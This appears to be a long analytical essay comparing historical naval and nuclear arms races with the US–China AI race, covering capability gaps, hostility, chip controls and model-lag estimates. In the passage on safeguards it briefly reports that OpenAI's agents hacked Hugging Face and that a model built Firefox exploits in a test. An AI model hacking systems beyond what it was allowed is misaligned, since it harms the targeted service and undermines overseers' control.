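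The Anglo-German naval race was most intense after 1908. The British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and the Germans feared a sudden British attack. Britain ordered eight capital ships in 1909, twice as many as some ministers wanted, and raised taxes partly to pay for them. Germany did not finish its ships as early as the Admiralty had feared. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, about 58 per cent of Britain's total and less than the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted. The gap was narrow enough to frighten Britain, but the fleets were never close to equal.

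The end of the race supports the view that the capability gap matters. Bönker thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, though German naval leaders refused to admit it. The German government had trouble raising new taxes, and a growing number of critics wanted to spend the money on the army instead. Hostility lasted until the war and beyond, so the race did not end because hostility faded. Diplomacy did not end it either. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in 1912, neither side would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage.

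The race also made the two countries more hostile to each other. Fleet reviews and ship launches became patriotic spectacles, and political parties and newspapers in both countries treated a powerful navy as proof of national greatness. The race therefore produced some of the hostility that historians find in 1912. Many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that Germany dominated British planning as much as people once thought, since Britain also had to defend its empire against other powers.

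### Britain's other challenger

Hall (1982) points out in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the American fleet was as large as the German one in 1913. Britain's traditional policy was to have a fleet as strong as the next two largest combined. By 1909 those two belonged to Germany and the United States, and the Admiralty gave up the policy because it could not afford to build against both and saw no sense in assuming that they would fight Britain together. Britain then concentrated on Germany, and even brought home the small squadron it had kept in American waters.

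This is some of the best historical evidence that hostility matters, because Britain faced two fleets of about the same size and raced against only one. The comparison is imperfect because the German fleet was just across the North Sea, while the American one was across the Atlantic. Britain also could not have defended Canada's long border, so it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the United States whatever it thought of American intentions.

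Britain's weakness may even have produced its friendship with the United States. During a dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, the United States had only three modern battleships, but Britain could not spare ships from Europe to confront it. Britain later deferred to the United States on a Central American canal and the Alaska–Canada border. Hall calls this outright appeasement. It fits the argument that states learn to get along when they cannot win a contest. However, Britain could not easily have won a war against every other great power either, and it did not appease all of them.

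### Britain and the United States, 1916–1930

Britain and the United States began a naval race even though they were friends. In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships, six battlecruisers and more than a hundred smaller vessels. In November 1918, just after the two countries had won a war together, American naval planners began describing Britain as a potential enemy. In 1919 the American navy's senior advisers suggested doubling the 1916 programme. The British fleet was still much stronger, so the threat to Britain came from ships that the Americans had not yet finished.

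John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how angry British leaders were. Prime Minister David Lloyd George said he would pawn his shirt rather than let America dominate the seas, and Admiral David Beatty vowed to resign before accepting second place. President Warren Harding privately said that the United States would race if the other powers refused a deal. The two countries were competing over status, trade and Britain's power to stop neutral ships in wartime. None of these leaders expected the other country to invade, but the closing gap in naval strength was enough to make their disputes look dangerous.

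The cost soon changed their minds. The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. Lloyd George feared competing against "the greatest resources in the world". Britain still had the larger fleet, but it behaved like a discouraged laggard because the United States could outbuild it.

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised a conference in Washington with a detailed plan for the main naval powers to stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap those under construction. According to 1914-1918-online, he also proposed fixing the tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships at a ratio of 10:10:6. The countries agreed to a modified version of the plan in 1922.

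Britain had strained its finances to stop Germany from reaching two-thirds of its naval strength, yet it accepted equality with the United States. Hostility must be part of the reason for the difference, since equality with a country Britain did not expect to fight did little harm to its security. But the United States, unlike Germany, could probably have overtaken Britain even if Britain had tried to stay ahead, and a treaty allowed Britain to accept equality at little expense.

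Competition then moved to cruisers, smaller warships that the 1922 treaty had not limited in number. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain wanted many cruisers with six-inch guns, while the United States wanted fewer but larger ones with eight-inch guns. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, American officers also argued that equal fleets would not mean equal power, because Britain had bases worldwide and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. Relations between the two countries reached a low point.

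President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald, new leaders who both favoured disarmament, helped break the deadlock. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* describes how Hoover's administration looked for a "yardstick" for comparing the different fleets. The two countries reached an agreement in London in 1930. In *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, Hoover claimed it would save the world perhaps $2.5 billion compared with what negotiators had discussed at Geneva. He was defending his own treaty, and his estimate assumed that navies would otherwise have built everything they had discussed.

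Hall concludes that the treaties let Britain give up its naval supremacy with little friction, though they did not end its rivalry with the United States. By 1936, threats from Germany and Japan were making the British and Americans less suspicious of each other.

Japan's experience under the same treaties was very different. Even in 1922, the American and Japanese navies considered each other the most likely enemy. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took up almost a third of national spending. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, wanted 70 per cent of American naval strength. He accepted 60 per cent in return for limits on British and American bases in the western Pacific. Those limits would have made Japan hard to attack. So even hostile states can stop racing when racing is expensive enough and an agreement leaves them fairly safe.

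The naval treaties between Britain, the United States and Japan did not survive the rise of Japan's militarists. In 1936 rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, who had opposed large increases in military spending. Japan was soon secretly building the most powerful battleships in the world, though its economy was far smaller than America's. Japan was more hostile than Britain, and it resumed the race even though the treaties had left it well behind the United States. The capability gap alone would suggest that Britain was more likely to do so, because the treaties had given it equality with the United States.

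### The first atomic bombs, 1939–1949

The American atomic bomb project began with fear of a German lead. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. German scientists had discovered how to split uranium atoms only months earlier, and the refugee physicists behind the letter knew how capable their former colleagues were. American spending rose sharply in 1942, the same year Germany decided against a large-scale bomb effort because it did not expect results in time to affect the war.

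In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found scientific papers showing that the German atomic bomb project was far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left soon afterwards because he saw no further reason to build a bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

Neither hostility towards Germany nor fear of a German lead can explain the last months of the Manhattan Project. The United States was no longer racing Germany, but it was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The government had also spent nearly $2 billion on the project, and James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 of political trouble if it produced nothing. An outsider looking only at the project's spending would not have known that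 the race with Germany was over.

The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project from spies, but he gave his own scientists modest resources until the United States used the bomb. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. This looks like catch-up pressure, because relations with the United States, though worsening, changed less in those two weeks than Stalin's view of what the bomb could do. However, the end of the war had also freed Soviet resources.

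The gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was very wide after the Second World War. Only the United States had the bomb, and the war had devastated the Soviet economy. But the Soviet Union needed only a few bombs to end the American monopoly, even if it could not match American production. It tested its first in August 1949, using an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on. The Soviet program sacrificed safety for speed and secrecy. Its plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied water to villages downstream. American plants also released radioactive material, so fear of falling behind was probably not the only reason for such carelessness.

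The United States was in much less of a hurry after the war. It had about 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, then 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. This faster growth began before the Soviet test, when American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Hostility explains the timing better than a closing gap does, because the Soviet Union had begun its blockade of West Berlin in June 1948. But the United States had also just tested designs that needed less material per bomb.

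### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1950

After the Soviet test, the United States had to decide whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A scientific committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against it, partly because it thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. In January 1950 President Harry Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he approved the programme within minutes.

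The United States was still far ahead of the Soviet Union in atomic bombs, but the hydrogen bomb threatened to make that stockpile obsolete, as Dreadnought had done to older battleships. Neither country had a hydrogen bomb yet, so neither led in the new weapon. A country can therefore feel the pressure of a close race even when it has a huge lead in existing weapons.

American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union from developing a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were working on one before Truman's decision to develop one. The United States tested a full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, one of those physicists, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the two countries were not in a trust dilemma that a reassuring gesture could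 have solved, because Soviet leaders were too hostile to find the gesture reassuring.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap comes closest to showing the effect of a change in the perceived capability gap alone, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already bitter enemies when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch showed that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by about 1962.

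President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but he expanded the American missile programme and sent medium-range missiles to Europe. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had only a handful. The belief in a missile gap had sped up the American build-up even though the United States was ahead.

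The United States kept expanding its missile force after the belief in a Soviet lead had collapsed. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet the administration asked Congress for more missiles the next month. It eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, while some Air Force generals wanted several times as many. McNamara thought 1,000 was the smallest number Congress would accept. Domestic politics therefore helped determine the size of the expansion, although fear of a Soviet lead may have started it.

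The Soviet Union, by contrast, really was behind, partly because the United States had built more missiles to close a gap that did not exist. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, and a year later Khrushchev tried to reduce the disadvantage by putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. After the United States forced him to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built ICBMs much faster. By 1972 it had about 1,600 in place or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones.

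### Détente and the end of the Cold War

Hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union eased in the early 1970s, a period known as détente. In 1972 they agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and to ban nearly all missile defences. The Soviet stockpile still grew from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 30,000 in 1980. The United States kept the same number of ICBMs but more than doubled its long-range warheads by putting several on each missile, and it made the warheads more accurate. If hostility were the main cause of the race, the race should have slowed during this period.

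Putting several warheads on each missile can make both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, neither side can destroy the other's whole force, because that would take 2,000 missiles. If each carries three, 667 missiles are enough, and the attacker still has 333 in reserve. Each side now has a reason to fire first in a crisis, though neither has built another missile.

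The United States developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but it kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty restricted those defences. The programme was well advanced by then, and the armed forces wanted to keep a technical advantage that the agreement allowed. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built when the United States built and also when it cut back.

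Détente is weaker evidence against the hostility explanation than it first appears. Weapons ordered in one decade often enter service in the next, so deployments in the 1970s partly reflected decisions made in more hostile years. Relations had also improved only modestly: the United States and the Soviet Union still supported opposite sides in wars around the world and aimed thousands of warheads at each other.

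Hostility fell much further after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan agreed to abolish a whole class of land-based missiles, although the Soviet Union could still have afforded to keep them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev followed eight days later. One reason was that both sides feared the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its weapons.

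Soviet capacity was falling too. Economic weakness was one of Gorbachev's reasons for seeking better relations, and the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. The United States could have extended its lead, but it reduced its own stockpile from about 21,000 warheads in 1990 to fewer than 11,000 in 2000. Both explanations fit this reduction. A country that no longer fears its rival has less reason to arm, and patent-race theory also predicts that a leader will relax when its rival drops out. However, the 1987 agreement came before the collapse, which makes it hard to attribute everything to Soviet weakness.

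### China's small arsenal and its recent growth

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not try to match either superpower. In 1967 the United States had about 31,000 warheads and China had a few dozen at most. One explanation is that China was discouraged because it was much too poor to catch up. But its leaders also said they did not need to. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, reports that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. A force that could survive an attack and hit a few cities would be enough to deter one.

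Zhang argues that China has built its nuclear forces to suit whichever country it considered its main enemy. In 1965 it planned missiles for use against both superpowers. After border clashes in 1969 it concentrated on the Soviet Union, and rushed a missile warhead into production before testing whether it worked. By the 1980s its leaders thought they could retaliate against Soviet cities, so they stopped expanding the force and producing material for new warheads. They had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but by then they regarded it as nearly an ally.

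According to Zhang, China's view of the United States changed again after 2011, and it came to see the United States as its main adversary. During Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, it decided how large its new force should be. It has built some 320 missile silos since 2020, and its arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the same total for January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier.

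The numerical gap between the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals does not explain the timing of China's expansion well. American reductions narrowed the gap from roughly a hundred to one in the mid-1980s to about thirteen to one in 2019, and for most of that time China made little effort to narrow it further. Its main expansion came after relations with the United States worsened. But Zhang also thinks that American missile defences and weapons for destroying Chinese missiles on the ground made China's small force vulnerable. In his account, hostility determined whose capabilities China worried about, and those capabilities determined how much it thought it had to build.

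Some American officials instead think China wants to equal the United States or to use nuclear threats against its neighbours. Maurer also thought China seemed to be seeking parity, and compared it to Japan in the 1930s. The Chinese government says it keeps only the minimum force it needs and will never join a nuclear arms race. China's behaviour once its force can reliably survive an attack should help to show which interpretation is right.

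The latest figures are inconclusive. China has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, but those two countries together have about thirteen times as many warheads in their military stockpiles. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a Pentagon finding that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the start of that year, China would need to add about 95 a year, and it added 20 in 2025. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think more warheads are already in production for future missiles (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026).

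### The cases by gap and hostility

The table puts the narrower gaps first and, within each group, the more hostile relationships.

| Case | Capability gap | Hostility | Racing | What slowed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950–55 | None at first in the new weapon | High | Intense on both sides | Nothing; both built it |
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1912 | Germany at about three-fifths of British strength | High and rising | Intense, especially after 1908 | British building, German finances and the needs of the German army |
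| United States and Soviet Union in the 1970s | Near parity | Lower, but not low | Continued, mostly through more and better warheads | Treaties limited only some weapons |
| Britain and the United States, 1916–30 | Narrowing towards parity | Low | Large plans, then competition in cruisers | Cost, domestic opposition and treaties |
| American bomb project, 1939–45 | Imagined German lead, then a large American one | Extreme | Intense, and almost entirely American | Germany's defeat removed the rival but not the project |
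| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Imagined Soviet lead, real American one | High | American build-up, followed by a Soviet one | Satellites corrected the belief but did not stop the build-up |
| United States and Japan, 1916–36 | Japan well behind | High among naval planners, and later among political leaders | Intense, then limited, then intense again | Cost and a treaty, until Japan abandoned it |
| Soviet bomb project, 1945–49 | American monopoly | Rising | Soviet crash programme, with slow American production until 1948 | Nothing; success led to the hydrogen bomb race |
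| China and the United States since 2011 | Wide but narrowing | Rising | Rapid Chinese growth | Continuing |
| China and the superpowers, 1964–2010 | Extremely wide | High, but towards different countries at different times | Little numerical competition | China decided it had enough |
| End of the Cold War, 1985–2000 | Widening American lead | Falling quickly | Large reductions | Better relations and Soviet collapse |

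Patent-race theory correctly predicts that some laggards will be discouraged, but it assumes that all competitors want a single prize. Tirpitz wanted a German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, Stalin wanted to end the American nuclear monopoly, and China wanted to be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The pressure to catch up was strong in these cases because all three thought they could gain something valuable without matching the leader. Germany's effort weakened when even its limited goal became too expensive.

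Leaders hurried most when they thought they were about to lose their lead, as in Britain in 1909 and the United States in 1942, 1950 and 1957. They exaggerated what the rival was doing in every case except 1950, when the United States feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Underestimating the Soviet atomic bomb programme in the late 1940s did not make the United States safer, because it made the programme's success more alarming. If leaders respond to the lead they think they have, better information about the gap could sometimes slow a race as much as a change in the gap itself.

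In past arms races, friendly relations limited racing more reliably than a narrow capability gap caused it. Britain and the United States began to race while on good terms, but they could settle for equality. Most of the severe races involved high hostility, though not all hostile states raced hard. A modest improvement in relations did little to slow racing in the 1970s, perhaps because governments had already committed to new weapons and their armed forces wanted to keep them.

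These lessons rest on a few famous cases. Historians write more about arms races than about hostile states that never began one, so hostility may seem to cause races more reliably than it does. The nuclear cases also involve many of the same governments and weapons. For example, the missile gap and the Soviet build-up that followed were parts of one long rivalry, so counting them as independent evidence would exaggerate how much we know.

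### How AI differs from warships and nuclear weapons

Governments were almost the only buyers of battleships, so when they stopped ordering them in 1922, the ships did not get built. Stopping also saved money, which helps explain why Lloyd George and Takahashi welcomed the treaty. Because AI companies sell mostly to private customers, an agreement to slow AI would reduce their sales and governments' tax revenue. The pressure on public budgets that helped end the naval race would be much weaker in an AI race, unless investors lost confidence in the companies.

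AI developers can also copy each other faster. Other navies needed about three years to build their first dreadnoughts. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to make a bomb, even with stolen designs, because it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. DeepSeek took four months to release a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. A thief who copied a finished model's file could run it at once on suitable chips, without repeating the training. Leading AI developers may therefore have to decide every few months, as Fisher did, whether to introduce something that will soon help their competitors.

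Fast copying has an uncertain effect on hostility. If leads never last, a government may worry less when a rival gets ahead. But it may also suspect that the rival got its technology by spying, and start treating ordinary scientific contacts as a threat. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, the United States and Britain shared less nuclear information even with each other.

Governments have no agreed unit for counting AI capability. Naval negotiators in 1922 could use tonnage, and nuclear negotiators in 1972 could count missile launchers. Even with tonnage, Britain and the United States spent years arguing over how to compare cruisers. Any unit chosen for AI would also leave something out, and competitors could shift their efforts to whatever it missed. Limits on battleships moved competition to cruisers, and limits on launchers moved it to multiple warheads. Limits on chips could push developers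 to work harder on better algorithms, which are harder to inspect.

A false belief about AI may also last longer than belief in the missile gap did, because satellites could count launchers but cannot show what a secret model can do. A government that remembers being surprised may assume the worst.

China could stop building nuclear weapons in the 1980s because its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack. It is unclear whether a country could decide that it had enough AI. If the main use of AI is to make an economy more productive, a country could accept second place, as many do with other technologies. But if AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, including the ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, a lagging country would not be safe at any fixed level of AI and would have to keep up with the leader. Limited goals like those of Tirpitz, Stalin and Mao would no longer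 make sense.

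## What the US–China record in AI shows

At the end of 2026, estimates of how far China's best AI models trailed America's ranged from about two to ten months, depending on who measured the gap and how. China was much further behind in computing power. The two governments have reacted to this gap, and to each other, for about ten years. The timing of their decisions helps show what they were reacting to, although the gap and relations between the two countries have sometimes changed together.

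### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the capability gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. This roughly compares China with the US, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a closed model on sale had reached the same score and the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

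The extra 29 days do not mean that Moonshot had slowed down, because with this method the lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, then drops. The lag also depends on the choice of starting date. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, twelve days before making it available to download. The lag to that date was only 52 days.

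The choice of test makes a bigger difference to the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. In October, Epoch's Alexander Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model at cybersecurity was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute measured a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025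 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

None of these estimates covers models that companies have not released. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put a model of the same class on general sale until 9 June. A comparison based on public releases would miss that part of the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

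China's disadvantage in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

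| What is compared | China's position |
|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, 93 days on 3 December |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months behind |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months behind |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months behind |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months behind |
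| Computing power received since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | About a seventh of the American total |
| Computing power of chips produced (Somala and Bye) | Huawei at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia |

Satellite photographs give a similar picture. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment visible on the roofs to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the highest figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

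China is only a few months behind the United States with a seventh of the computing power, partly because Chinese companies have relied on American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia alone (Stewart, 2026, in an earlier *Epoch Brief*).

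The gap in models therefore depends partly on what the United States allows or fails to prevent. Countries with similar models can also differ greatly in power. If two countries have equally good models but one has seven times the computing power, that country can run seven times as many copies, which would matter a great deal in searching for software flaws.

### China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player. Two months later China's State Council published its AI plan for 2030. The intermediate aims were to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to lead in some areas by 2025. The council admitted that China was still behind developed countries, especially in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips.

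The capability gap seems to have mattered before hostility did. Trump hosted Xi cordially in Florida in April 2017, and the trade war did not begin until 2018. But AlphaGo's victories may have publicised China's AI plan more than they caused it. Officials were already drafting it when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, and China had published a similar plan for advanced manufacturing in 2015. The AI plan could reflect pressure to catch up or just ordinary industrial policy.

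American hostility then grew, partly in response to China's technological ambitions. In its December 2017 National Security Strategy, the Trump administration accused China of trying to erode American security and prosperity. It justified its 2018 tariffs partly by saying that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology. This fits the argument that a laggard's effort to close a gap can make the leader hostile, though the United States had many other complaints about Chinese trade.

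### The chip controls of October 2022

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No Chinese model had recently alarmed US officials, so a closing gap in models cannot have prompted the restrictions. But relations between the two countries had been poor for years and got worse that August, when China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island.

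A narrowing gap in chips may have contributed. In July 2022 the consultancy TechInsights reported that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had produced a more advanced chip than many analysts thought it could. Sullivan's speech in September, which set the goal of keeping as large a lead as possible, also suggests that officials were worried about the future. They acted while the United States was far ahead, as a leader with a preventive motive would if it expected its lead to shrink.

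The controls in turn changed the gap. Cottier and Bye blame them for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. Chan found that the controls also led China to put more effort into making its own chips. American hostility was therefore partly responsible for the size of the gap in computing power after 2022.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

The release of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025 is the clearest case of the perceived gap changing while hostility stayed much the same. A month earlier, another DeepSeek model had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of standard tests, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call.

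Surprise probably mattered more than the size of the gap. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro would be in 2026. But Americans had expected export controls to keep China further behind, and DeepSeek said it had trained its models cheaply.

Some of what looks like an American reaction to DeepSeek had begun earlier. The Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports on 13 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, before the stock market reacted to R1. An analyst with monthly data could easily count both as responses to the closing gap.

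Later American decisions followed the trade dispute more closely than the capability gap. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. American tariffs on Chinese goods had just reached 145 per cent. In July, after the two countries had agreed a truce, the administration said it would let sales resume, although Chinese models had not fallen back since April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers needed and China had restricted.

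The reversal is better evidence about bargaining than about trust. China had found something the United States could not easily do without, and the United States gave up a control to get it. A leading country that was purely hostile, or that cared only about its lead in AI, might have refused the deal.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Fifteen months later, an American company moved ahead. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that only selected organisations should have it, to let them repair their software first. Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

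Anthropic's caution resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more precautions when it is further ahead. But Anthropic's closest competitors were other American companies, so the episode provides little evidence about China. The restriction also ended quickly, since Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, about two months later.

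Western governments worried about attackers in general. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from people who would misuse them. Events that autumn support that view. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, which was months behind the leading model, used published security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

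Chinese developers seem to have put less effort into safeguards than into capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks. This is consistent with pressure to catch up, but Z.ai might have neglected safeguards anyway, since users can remove them from a downloaded model. A comparison with American open-weight models would be more informative. The leaders have also been careless, as OpenAI showed when its agents hacked Hugging Face.

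As AI models became more capable, fear of catastrophe gave the US and China a reason to talk as well as compete. By mid-September, that fear had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Atlantic Council, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026).

### Public spending and military use

Government spending is a more direct sign of racing between states than company spending is. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry has a computing target for 2030 backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than the five-year Chinese total. The Chinese figure may include company money as well as state money.

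American public spending on AI is small compared with private spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1 per cent of what the four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

Military interest is nevertheless growing. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them separately. This figure isn't comparable with its earlier AI requests of under $2 billion, because it covers drones and other vehicles as well as software. China does not publish an equivalent figure. In its 2019 defence white paper, it said that war was becoming more "intelligent", which in Chinese military writing means that AI will help direct weapons and decisions.

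Both armed forces would probably want cheap drones after watching the war in Ukraine, so these figures do not show that either side is reacting to the other.

### How Beijing sees its position

Chinese leaders have been fairly open about being behind. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's success, Xi told a Politburo study session on AI that China should face up to the gap and redouble its efforts. He called for self-reliance and named basic theory and key technologies as weaknesses, much as the State Council had in 2017. If Xi believed this, he still thought China was behind after DeepSeek's success. But he was also trying to motivate officials, who might have relaxed if he had said China was winning.

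Chinese commentators also watch the gap closely. She Zongming (2026) asks in the title of an October article, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has restored the honour of Chinese models. He describes two gloomy months in which American companies released one leading model after another while Chinese companies released few. In his account, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had reduced China's lag from over a year to about four months, but people then began to doubt that the progress was real, and some said that Chinese models depended on distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own technical innovations, and She Zongming points out that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had made distillation harder.

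His article gives one informed observer's view of the gap, not the government's. Still, it suggests that the pressure to catch up comes partly from pride, and it shows how fast the mood can change. When K3.1 Pro appeared, it was three points behind the best American model on an index of general ability. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, who had released new models since (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)).

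China's treatment of American chips is better evidence of its motives than its speeches. Hart says that Chinese buyers have avoided the chips even where the United States has granted licences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, says Beijing chose this to encourage self-reliance. A government that wanted only to catch up as fast as possible would buy the best chips it could get. China seems willing to accept slower progress now to be harder to cut off later, which fits fear of the United States better than pressure to catch up alone. Beijing may also want to protect Huawei from a competitor.

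### The autumn of 2026

Between September and November 2026, diplomacy between the two countries improved while American controls became stricter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 September | Trump hosts Xi at the White House |
| 25 September | The White House announces a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
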